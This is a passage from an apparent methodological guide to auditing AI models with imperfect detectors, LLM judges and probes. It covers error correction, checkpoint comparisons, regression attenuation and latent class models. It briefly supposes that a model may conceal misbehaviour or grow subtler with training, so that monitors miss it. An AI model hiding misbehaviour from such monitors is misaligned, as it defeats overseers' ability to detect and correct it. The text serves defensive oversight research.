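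The 100% sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it rests on a check of only 50 unflagged runs. Finding no violations in those 50 is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among all 882 unflagged runs, or roughly 50 missed violations. About 238 of the judge's 331 flags are probably correct, so its sensitivity could be as low as 82%. At that sensitivity, Opus 4.8's corrected rate would be about 25% instead of 22.6%. Caldwell and colleagues treat the uncorrected rates as their main result and use the corrected ones to check how much the judge's errors could matter.

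## Comparing models and estimating relationships with noisy measurements

Developers often use an audit to compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Suppose two checkpoints both misbehave in 10% of cases, and the same detector examines both. Its specificity is 98% each time, but its sensitivity falls from 90% on the earlier checkpoint to 50% on the later one, perhaps because training made the misbehaviour subtler. The flagged rates are

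earlier checkpoint: 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

later checkpoint: 0.5 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.8%.

The flagged rate drops by more than a third, although the model behaves no better. The drop comes from differential error, because the detector misses a larger share of cases on one checkpoint than on the other. Examining more cases would only make the false improvement look more certain.

### When models can share error rates

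The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer of 10% for both checkpoints if the auditor uses each checkpoint's own error rates. Measuring the error rates only once is tempting because it halves the labelling, and ScopeBench applied one specificity to all eight of its models. But if the auditor applies the earlier checkpoint's error rates to both, the specificity cancels out and the estimated difference is

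(6.8% − 10.8%) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = −4.5 percentage points.

The correction makes the false improvement slightly larger than the 4.0 points in the raw rates.

The same detector error rates can be used for different models if the detector's verdict depends only on whether the behaviour is present, not on other differences between the models, such as writing style. Fiedler tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. An answer key supplied the trusted labels. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

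The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals, for the judge Mistral Large.

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
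| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma, the better model, looked worse. The shared correction then divided this error by 0.38 (the judge's sensitivity plus specificity on Qwen, minus 1), which nearly tripled it. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Tuned PPI gave the right direction, but its interval was also too high to include the true difference.

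Fiedler recommends checking whether the sum of sensitivity and specificity differs between the models before using shared error rates to correct their results. The maths results passed this check because the 95% interval for the difference in the sums included zero, but the shared correction still showed a clear difference between two almost equal models. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference in the sums.

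The sum can also stay the same when sensitivity and specificity both change. If sensitivity falls by 5 points and specificity rises by 5, the flagged rate drops by 5 points at any prevalence. Auditors should therefore compare the two rates separately. In maths, the judge's sensitivity was 6.0 points lower for Gemma, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.9, which would have warned auditors that the judge's errors differed between models.

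Labelling a random sample from each checkpoint is safer. With 10,000 transcripts and 600 trusted labels per checkpoint, tuned PPI would estimate the difference in the opening example to within about 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 from the labels alone. The false improvement of 4 points would probably disappear. Running both checkpoints on the same tasks makes task difficulty affect both rates in the same way, which can narrow the interval further if the calculation pairs the results by task.

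### Judges with access to the correct answer

A detector's sensitivity can fall between checkpoints just because the later one gets more answers right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how giving judges a reference answer affects their search for errors in reasoning. Each of three models wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists labelled most of the 237 solutions, a debate between language models labelled all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed each label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

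Eight language models then judged the solutions, with and without an answer labeled correct in the prompt. Providing the answer raised their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 63.7% to 79.6%. Sensitivity rose by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong final answer. On solutions with a right final answer but a false step, it changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). The judges seem to have used the provided answer mainly to check the final answer. Flagging only the solutions with a wrong final answer would give a balanced accuracy of 88.8% without any check of the reasoning.

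A further experiment kept the solutions fixed and changed only the certified answer. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the researchers certified that answer as correct. The share of these solutions that seven of the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had located the exact false step. The judges passed 1.1% of these cases when given the true answer and 55.4% when given the matching false answer.

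The reverse change misled the judges too. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers certified as correct a wrong answer taken from another model's solution, and the flagged share rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge placed the error in a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. To an auditor, such an explanation would look like evidence that the judge had checked the argument.

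These experiments show that judges depend on whether a supplied answer matches the conclusion, but not that a judge without an answer relies on the conclusion. Relying on a supplied answer is sensible when that answer is correct, but Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. The evidence on right answers with false steps is thinner. It comes from 24 solutions, only two of which had an error that undermined the main argument.

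This dependence matters for comparisons because models differ in how often their answers are right. The published averages imply that judges shown the answer caught about 95% of errors in solutions with wrong answers and 44% in those with right answers. Suppose two checkpoints both make a reasoning error in 40% of their solutions, but three-quarters of the earlier checkpoint's flawed solutions end in a wrong answer and only a quarter of the later one's do. The judge's sensitivity would be 82% on the earlier checkpoint and 57% on the later one, so the later checkpoint would appear to reason better. Withholding the answer would shrink the gap in sensitivity from about 25 points to 6. An auditor can also report sensitivity separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.

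### How noise weakens a relationship

Auditors also want to know what accompanies a behaviour, such as whether a model acts more cautiously when its written reasoning treats the situation as a test. An auditor could have a judge score each transcript for test-related reasoning, then use regression to fit a straight line that predicts caution from the score. The slope is the expected rise in caution when the score is one unit higher.

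Let X be the true amount of test-related reasoning, W = X + U the judge's score, and Y the model's caution, measured without error for now. Caution depends on X through

Y = βX + other influences,

where β is the true slope. The regression can only use W, and it estimates

Cov(W, Y) / Var(W).

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the noise U is unrelated to X and to the other influences on caution, it adds nothing to the covariance, so Cov(W, Y) is β × Var(X). But it does add to the variance in the denominator. The estimated slope is therefore

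β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)) = β × reliability ratio.

If the true slope is 1 and the reliability ratio is 0.6, the estimated slope is 0.6. Adding transcripts would not reduce this attenuation.

Adding a second variable can turn this modest error into a false discovery. Suppose the auditor includes the length of the reasoning, which a program can count exactly. Length has no effect on caution, but it has a correlation of 0.7 with test-related reasoning. If both true variables have a variance of 1, the regression gives these slopes:

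| | True slope | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Test-related reasoning | 1 | 0.43 |
| Length of reasoning | 0 | 0.40 |

The regression estimates the effect of test-related reasoning by comparing transcripts of the same length. Holding length fixed removes 0.7², or 49%, of the real variation in X, but none of the noise. This leaves a real variance of 0.51 and a noise variance of 0.67, so the score's reliability among transcripts of the same length is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.67), or 0.43. Part of the missing effect then appears in the slope for length, because length carries information about X that the noisy score has lost. That slope is 0.7 × (1 − 0.43), or 0.40.

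An auditor could easily conclude that longer reasoning makes the model cautious. If the other influences on caution also have a variance of 1, about 100 transcripts would usually be enough to make the slope for length statistically significant. The noise in one variable has made an irrelevant one look like a cause, even though controlling for more variables normally helps avoid false conclusions.

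### Noisy outcomes and yes-or-no labels

Noise in an outcome causes fewer problems than noise in a predictor. If the auditor measures caution as Y + V, where V is noise unrelated to the predictors, the slope is still right on average because V changes neither the covariance nor the predictor variance it is divided by. The slope's interval is wider, however. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that such errors add scatter without a systematic bias, because the positive and negative ones average out.

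A yes-or-no outcome does not have this protection. A detector with the same error rates for every case multiplies the slope by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.76 for a detector with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity. If the error rates vary with the predictor, the data can show an effect where none exists. The comparison of checkpoints is an example, with the checkpoint as the predictor and the flag as the outcome.

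When a yes-or-no label is the predictor, the damage depends on the prevalence. Suppose an auditor compares the average caution of flagged and unflagged transcripts. Both groups contain some transcripts that belong in the other, so the difference shrinks to

true difference × (share of flagged transcripts with the behaviour − share of unflagged transcripts with it).

This assumes that the misclassified transcripts are otherwise typical. If half the transcripts contain the behaviour, the multiplier for the same detector is 0.95 − 0.17 = 0.78. If only 2.6% do, it is about 0.35, because most of the flags are false.

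Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, warn that even error rates below 1% can cause substantial bias. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2% of cases, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags another 0.9% of cases. Only 69% of its flags are then correct, and the estimated difference between flagged and unflagged cases would be 31% too small, even though more than 99% of the labels are right.

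With more than two categories, errors can increase an estimate as well as shrink it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when audits of insurance prices infer people's race from their names and addresses, each estimated group effect is a weighted mixture of the true effects. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that sorts transcripts into types of unfaithfulness. If the true effect is 1 for a mild type and 4 for a severe one, and a fifth of the transcripts labeled mild are really severe, the estimated effect for the mild type is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

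### Corrections that use the size of the noise

The simplest correction divides the slope by the reliability ratio, so a slope of 0.6 with a reliability ratio of 0.6 becomes 1. This assumes a single noisy predictor, a straight-line relationship, and noise that is unrelated to both the truth and the outcome. The reliability ratio must also apply to the cases in the regression. If the auditor used 0.5 instead of 0.6, the corrected slope would be 1.2. The correction multiplies the slope and its confidence interval by the same factor, so it cannot make an insignificant relationship significant.

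If the outcome is yes or no, the model is usually nonlinear, so the division is only approximate. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) recovered 81% to 88% of the true effects in its tests before applying the division to a model of this kind. It warns that the method may overcorrect when the outcome is more strongly nonlinear.

Dividing the slope by the reliability is also not enough when there are other predictors. In the example with length, dividing 0.43 by 0.6 gives 0.72, which is still too low, and doesn't remove the false effect of 0.40 for length. The auditor has to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores and then solve for both slopes together, which gives 1 for the score and 0 for length.

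Regression calibration takes a different route, by replacing each noisy score with a prediction of the true value. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) lists it among the standard approaches. The steps are:

1. On a validation sample, the auditor fits a regression that predicts the trusted score from the judge's score and every other predictor.
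2. The auditor uses this regression to predict the true score for all the transcripts.
3. The auditor regresses the outcome on the predicted score and the other predictors.
4. To get an interval, the auditor resamples both datasets and repeats all the steps.

In the example, with every variable centred on zero, the prediction is 0.43 × the judge's score + 0.40 × length. Using this prediction in step 3 gives the correct slopes of 1 and 0. Leaving length out of step 1 would give slopes of 0.72 and 0.40 again.

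Regression calibration assumes that the judge's score adds no information about the outcome once the true score and the other predictors are known. A judge that reads the whole transcript can violate this, for instance by giving higher scores for test-related reasoning when the model acted cautiously. The method also assumes that the relationship between the judge's scores and the true scores in the validation sample holds for the other transcripts.

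Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, deliberately makes the noise worse to learn how it affects the result. The auditor adds artificial noise to the scores, repeats the regression many times at each noise level, and plots the average slope. In the example with one predictor, the slopes would be:

| Added noise, as a multiple of the original noise variance | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
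| 1 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.33 |

The auditor then fits a curve to these points and extends it back to −1, where the total noise would be zero. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) uses a quadratic curve for this step. Here a quadratic gives a slope of only 0.85 at −1, while the true slope is 1. SIMEX therefore depends on choosing the right shape of curve as well as knowing the noise variance. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that there has been very little work on SIMEX with errors in several variables at once.

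Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied SIMEX directly to a language model's scores to find which features of an interview answer predict its contribution to a study's findings. GPT-5.4 scored the contribution and most of the features for 16,940 answers from 343 interviews. In the ordinary regression, seven of ten features were statistically significant, and relevance to the research question was by far the strongest predictor. After SIMEX, relevance was still the strongest, but only four features were significant, and the estimated effect of spontaneity fell to almost zero.

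That pattern would be expected if noise in the strongest feature had made weaker ones look important, although the wider uncertainty from SIMEX would also make some features lose significance. However, the correction relies on doubtful inputs. Ivey and colleagues set the amount of noise using the judge's agreement with people on 100 answers, chosen so that each rating appeared equally often. Ratings of ordinary answers probably vary less, which would make the judge's scores less reliable than the balanced sample implied. The same judge also scored the outcome, so its errors in the features and the outcome may be related, which SIMEX does not account for.

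Yes-or-no labels need different versions of these methods. The variant MC-SIMEX flips labels at random instead of adding noise. Christensen and colleagues propose a "coupled-label bootstrap" for researchers who know a classifier's error rates only from a separate dataset without outcomes. It generates artificial pairs of true and mistaken labels at those error rates, measures how far the mistakes shift the estimate, and corrects for the shift. Like the other methods in this group, it requires the errors to be almost unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the other variables.

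### A second measurement as an instrument

An auditor who does not know the size of the noise may be able to measure the same quantity twice. Economists call a variable like the second measurement an instrumental variable, where "instrument" has a narrower meaning than a measuring tool. If W₁ and W₂ are two scores for the same transcript, the estimate is

Cov(W₂, Y) / Cov(W₂, W₁).

If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the numerator is β × Var(X) and the denominator is Var(X), so the ratio equals β. The second score can be much noisier than the first without causing bias, although the interval will be wider.

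The difficult assumption is that the errors are unrelated. If both scores shared half of the noise variance in the example, the denominator would rise from 1 to 1.33 and the estimate would fall to 0.75. With yes-or-no labels, the method overestimates the effect even when the two detectors err independently. With 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, the estimate would be 1/0.76, or 1.32 times the true effect.

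Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, used one language model's scores as an instrument for another's. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 job tasks for how much AI could assist with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored a fifth of the same tasks. Using the instrument raised the score's coefficient in a wage regression from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya takes the rise as direct evidence that the scores contained classical measurement error and that the method corrected it.

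The agreement between models is a reason for doubt. On 114 tasks, Haiku's scores correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's but only 0.41 with those of GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. However, related models may agree because they make the same mistakes, which would leave part of the attenuation uncorrected. GPT-4o-mini might just be noisier, but a noisy instrument with independent errors is better than a precise one with shared errors. The same correction also lowered another coefficient from 0.048 to 0.041, moving it further from the 0.234 that an unrelated instrument had given.

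In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) create the second measurement by splitting the original data. For example, a researcher could randomly split a source's passages into two halves, estimate the source's political slant from each half, and use one estimate as the instrument for the other. They reanalysed a study of more than half a million German parliamentary speeches, which had found that speeches with language more typical of women got fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the estimated effect became 50% to 100% larger.

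Canen and Enamorado's method does not need trusted labels, but it removes only the errors that differ between the halves. They define the target as the model's own average output for a given text. If a judge consistently scores politeness as caution, the error will appear in both halves and the correction will not remove it. Running one judge twice with different random seeds has the same limitation.

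### Using a random validation sample

Auditors sometimes show that a judge usually agrees with people and then use its scores without correction. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue against this approach for studies that simulate human participants with language models. In one comparison they cite of 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining the model's output with a human sample and adjusting for the differences.

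Egami and colleagues introduced a general method of this kind in 2023, called design-based supervised learning. Like PPI, it uses trusted labels on a random sample to correct averages over the full dataset. For a regression, the auditor has to correct the averages that determine the slope. If every variable has an average of zero, these are

corrected average of X² = average of W² over all cases + average of (X² − W²) in the sample

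corrected average of XY = average of WY over all cases + average of (XY − WY) in the sample,

and the slope is the corrected average of XY divided by the corrected average of X². The auditor can still read some groups at higher rates and weight the labels, as when estimating sensitivity.

In the running example, the average of W² is 1.67, and the validation sample shows that this is too high by 0.67. Suppose the judge also gives higher scores to transcripts in which it detects caution, which raises the average of WY from 1.0 to 1.4. The ordinary slope would be 1.4/1.67, or 0.84, and dividing by the reliability ratio would overcorrect it to 1.4. The validation sample also shows the excess of 0.4 in WY, and subtracting both excesses gives a corrected slope of 1.0/1.0, or 1.

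This method makes no assumption about the pattern of the judge's errors, so it is the best choice when the auditor can get trusted labels for cases with known outcomes. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. The interval may be wide when there are few labels, because the auditor has to use them to estimate how the errors relate to the outcome.

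*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how much the pattern of errors can affect an estimate. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. Regressing pay on this label gave an estimate that remote jobs paid about 9% more, while a correction based on a validation sample gave about 15%. In 200 resampled datasets, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected value.

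The label missed 55% of the remote jobs, but a check of the flagged advertisements would have found almost no errors, because the label's false-positive rate was below 1%. Among similar jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than those it caught. The model tended to catch remote jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long advertisement mentioned it once. The jobs in those long advertisements were often better paid. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the bias fell by two-thirds.

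An audit could have the same problem if its detector misses the most skilful concealment. To find such misses, readers in Farahat's method check both flagged and unflagged cases in every group of similar cases, without seeing the outcome. In this study, when a person could see the salary, their judgements changed with pay about three times as steeply as when they read blind, although the difference was not conclusive.

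When effects differ between groups, a regression slope gives more weight to the effect in the smaller group, even after the label is corrected. If 13% of the jobs are remote, an ordinary regression puts 81% of its weight on the effect for those jobs. After correction, the pay advantage was about 13% for jobs that were remote and 23% for those that were not. An auditor who regresses harm on a rare behaviour should likewise specify whether they want to estimate the effect in cases where the behaviour occurs or in cases where it doesn't.

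### Probes and attribution scores

These studies corrected measurements of interviews, job tasks, speeches and advertisements. Few published studies seem to apply the same regression corrections to probe scores or attribution scores, so the methods are mostly untried on those tools. Whether they would work there depends on the kind of error in each tool's scores.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a reason to doubt that probe errors are classical. A probe for one concept can also pick up another that tends to occur with it. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. The most accurate probes on Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same accuracy, but edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between scores for good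 and bad service, depending on the probe. The range for Gemma-2-9B was 25% to 63%. Training on data in which the two opinions were unrelated removed most of the systematic shift.

Such a probe returns something like T + αN, where T is the target, N is the unwanted concept and α is the strength of the contamination. Suppose T and N are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and α is 0.5. If T has no effect on the outcome and N has an effect of 1, the true slope for T is 0, but the slope for the probe's score would be 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The noise creates a relationship instead of weakening one, and dividing by the reliability ratio of 0.8 would increase the slope to 0.5.

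A second probe would not necessarily help. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) retrained part-of-speech probes on two separate halves of its sentences as a robustness check. This is one way to get the second measurement that an instrumental variable requires. But if service and food are correlated in both halves of the training data, both probes will partly measure food, and their errors will be related. The correction would then remove only the noise from the choice of training sentences.

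Reducing the contamination before the regression is better. When Klein removed the directions associated with gender from the activations before training a probe to distinguish surgeons from nurses, edits to gender moved the probe's score by 7% of the gap between the occupations instead of 22%, and accuracy was almost unchanged. This works only for concepts the auditor has thought of and can label. A random validation sample would also correct for concepts the auditor hasn't thought of, if people can supply trusted labels for the probe's target.

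Attribution scores are often too small as well as noisy. If every score were exactly half the true effect, a regression on the scores would give a slope twice the true one, and dividing by a reliability ratio could not correct it. Erramilli rescaled gradient scores by a number fitted to actual interventions, which is similar to regression calibration, although the purpose was to predict further interventions.

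Design-based supervised learning should work well for attribution scores, because activation patching can supply the trusted values without human readers. For example, an auditor might want to know whether the attention heads that contribute most to a behaviour also change most during further training. The auditor could score every head with attribution patching, apply activation patching to a random sample of heads, and use the differences between the two scores to correct the estimated slope relating contribution to change. The sample must include heads with low scores, since some of them may have large effects that the gradient approximation missed.

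## Combining several imperfect tools when trusted labels are missing

For some targets, such as whether a model intended to deceive, nobody can supply labels with much confidence. An auditor may still have several tools for classifying the same transcripts, but agreement among the tools does not guarantee that their classifications are correct.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges with the same target disagree on 10% of transcripts, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 10%. Agreement puts no upper limit on their errors, because two judges that always agree may both be right or may make the same mistakes.

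Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about the errors, any pattern of verdicts from any number of tools is compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that the tools flag true cases at least as often as clean ones doesn't help, because they might still flag both equally often.

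### Counting the unknowns

The usual extra assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the truth about a transcript is given, one tool's mistakes are unrelated to another's. If θ is the prevalence, the chance that two detectors both flag a transcript is then

θ × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).

Statisticians call this a latent class model, because the true class of each transcript is hidden. The first requirement for a single solution is that the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two detectors can produce four combinations of verdicts, but only three of their shares are independent, because the four add up to 1. That is fewer than the five unknowns, which are the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities.

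| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tools, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tools, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tools, one population | 15 | 9 |

The second row comes from Hui and Walter (1980), *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. A second population doubles the free numbers but adds only one unknown, its prevalence, if the tools have the same error rates in both populations. The two prevalences must also differ.

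Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates. This is reassuring because two skin tests don't obviously make independent errors. Hui and Walter's example of tests with unrelated bases is an X-ray and a blood test.

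The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped and both tests are worse than chance. An auditor has to rule it out by assuming that at least one tool is better than chance.

Finding two suitable populations is hard. The schistosomiasis study *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* planned to use slaughtered and live animals as its two populations, but dropped the design because the disease seemed about equally common in both. An auditor could easily find two checkpoints with different rates of misbehaviour, but a detector's sensitivity may also differ between them, so splitting one model's transcripts by type of task is a little safer.

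With three tools, one population is enough. Let J stand for a tool's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Under conditional independence, the covariance between the verdicts of tools 1 and 2 is

θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂,

and the average product of all three tools' deviations from their own flagged shares is

θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃.

The three covariances and this product determine θ and the three values of J, except that the mirror-image solution fits equally well. Each tool's sensitivity and specificity then follow from θ, its J and its flagged share.

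Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted this model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three radiologists had read for thickening of the lining of the lungs. They estimated that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth would have given lower rates of 14%, 25% and 16%, because each radiologist's vote helps decide the majority, and a case that two or more of them missed counts as normal. The estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because only about 5% of the workers had the condition.

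### Reliability from three correlations

Three tools that return scores instead of verdicts can reveal one another's reliability in a similar way. If the errors are independent of one another and of the truth, two tools' scores correlate only because both reflect the true value, and their correlation is the product of each tool's correlation with it. The square of a tool's correlation with the truth is its reliability ratio, so

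reliability of tool 1 = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

If the correlations are 0.6 between tools 1 and 2, 0.5 between tools 1 and 3, and 0.4 between tools 2 and 3, the reliability of tool 1 is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.48 for tool 2 and 0.33 for tool 3.

If 0.1 of the 0.6 came from errors that tools 1 and 2 share, the correct reliability of tool 1 would be 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4, or about 0.63, so the shared errors made tool 1 look more reliable than it is. Errors shared by tools 2 and 3 would instead make tool 1 look less reliable than it is.

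The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, which is a useful warning. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured the responsiveness of 25 models in three ways: self-reports on a questionnaire, human ratings of the models' behaviour, and language-model judges' ratings of the same behaviour. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.53 with the self-reports and 0.59 with the human ratings, but the self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.18. The formula would give the judges a reliability of 0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18, or about 1.7, when the maximum is 1. One explanation is that the judges and the self-reports share something that human raters lack. With only 25 models, though, the excess could be due to chance, as Contreras acknowledges.

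### What shared errors do to the estimates

The invented audit from earlier has 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain concealment. Three judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The second judge copies the first judge's verdict on some transcripts, while the third errs independently. The table shows what the latent class model would estimate from a very large sample.

| | No copying | Second judge copies half the time | Second judge always copies |
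|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (truth: 10%) | 10% | 14.6% | 17% |
| Sensitivity of judges 1 and 2 (truth: 80%) | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Specificity of judges 1 and 2 (truth: 90%) | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of judge 3 (truth: 80%) | 80% | 52% | 43% |
| Specificity of judge 3 (truth: 90%) | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The model treats all agreement as evidence of accuracy. When the second judge always copies the first, the model takes their shared verdict as the truth and counts every disagreement as an error by the third judge. The third judge is the only one contributing independent information, but an auditor who relied on the estimates would probably discard it. With three tools and seven unknowns, the model fits the data perfectly in all three columns, so checking the fit would not reveal the copying.

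Tools can make the same errors without copying each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the sensitivity of every medical test may depend on how severe the condition is. Suppose half of all concealment is blatant and half is subtle, and two unrelated detectors each catch 95% of the blatant cases and 40% of the subtle ones. Each misses 32.5% of cases overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 11% of cases, but they both miss 18% because the subtle cases are hard for both.

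### Evidence that tools share errors

Language-model judges often learn from overlapping data and receive the same prompt, so their errors can be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two answers in 1,133 cases with known labels. The judges were five open-weight models, each used with two prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. With the same correction used for related transcripts from one task, the ten judges measured an average error rate only as precisely as about 3.5 independent judges would (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5).

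More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of the cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, as the correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07.

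The evidence on whether related models make similar errors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in one dataset but the reverse in another. But asking the same model repeatedly is clearly a poor substitute for a second judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model provided only as much information as one or two independent ratings, and a standard latent class model underestimated the error rates.

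Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The study scored answers against the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from the ones that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

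Few studies seem to have directly measured shared errors among probes. But such errors are likely when probes learn from the same data. In Klein's restaurant reviews, for example, any probe for the service could also pick up opinions of the food.

### Why a majority vote stays biased

Like a single detector, a majority vote has its own sensitivity and specificity. If three judges with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity err independently, their majority has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 97.2%. At a prevalence of 1%, the majority flags 3.7% of transcripts, compared with 10.7% for a single judge. Voting helps, but the flagged share is still nearly four times the true rate. If the second judge always copies the first, the majority verdict is always the same as the first judge's.

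More sophisticated voting can't do much about shared errors either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a latent class method. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

### Correcting an analysis without trusted labels

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) use three or more imperfect tools to correct the final analysis rather than the individual labels. Their method, debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements (DMM), can estimate a prevalence or a regression in which the hidden label is either the predictor or the outcome.

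DMM relaxes conditional independence by requiring the tools' errors to be independent only among transcripts with the same true label and the same observed features, including the other variables in the regression. The features can include length, topic or a numerical summary of the text, so all the tools can be less accurate on long transcripts if the auditor includes length as a feature. Both true classes must occur at every combination of features, every tool must provide some information about the true label, and the auditor must know that at least one tool is better than chance.

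The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor splits the transcripts into several parts. For each part, a latent class model fitted to the other parts estimates how each tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on the features.
2. Each verdict, coded 1 or 0, becomes M = (verdict + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single transcript, and its average is 1 for true cases and 0 for clean ones.
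3. With three tools, the auditor combines the values into H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.
4. The analysis counts each transcript as a true case with weight H and as a clean one with weight 1 − H. The average of H estimates the prevalence.

The formula for H protects against mistakes in the first step. Suppose a wrong error rate for tool 1 makes M₁ average 1.1 instead of 1 on true cases, and the other two averages are correct. H then averages 1.1 + 1.1 + 1 − 2.2, which is still 1. If there are small mistakes about several tools, only the products of those mistakes affect H's average.

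H is right only on average, so its value for a single transcript is meaningless. For example, with three judges that each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a transcript that two judges flag gets 1.76, while one that all three flag gets only 0.71.

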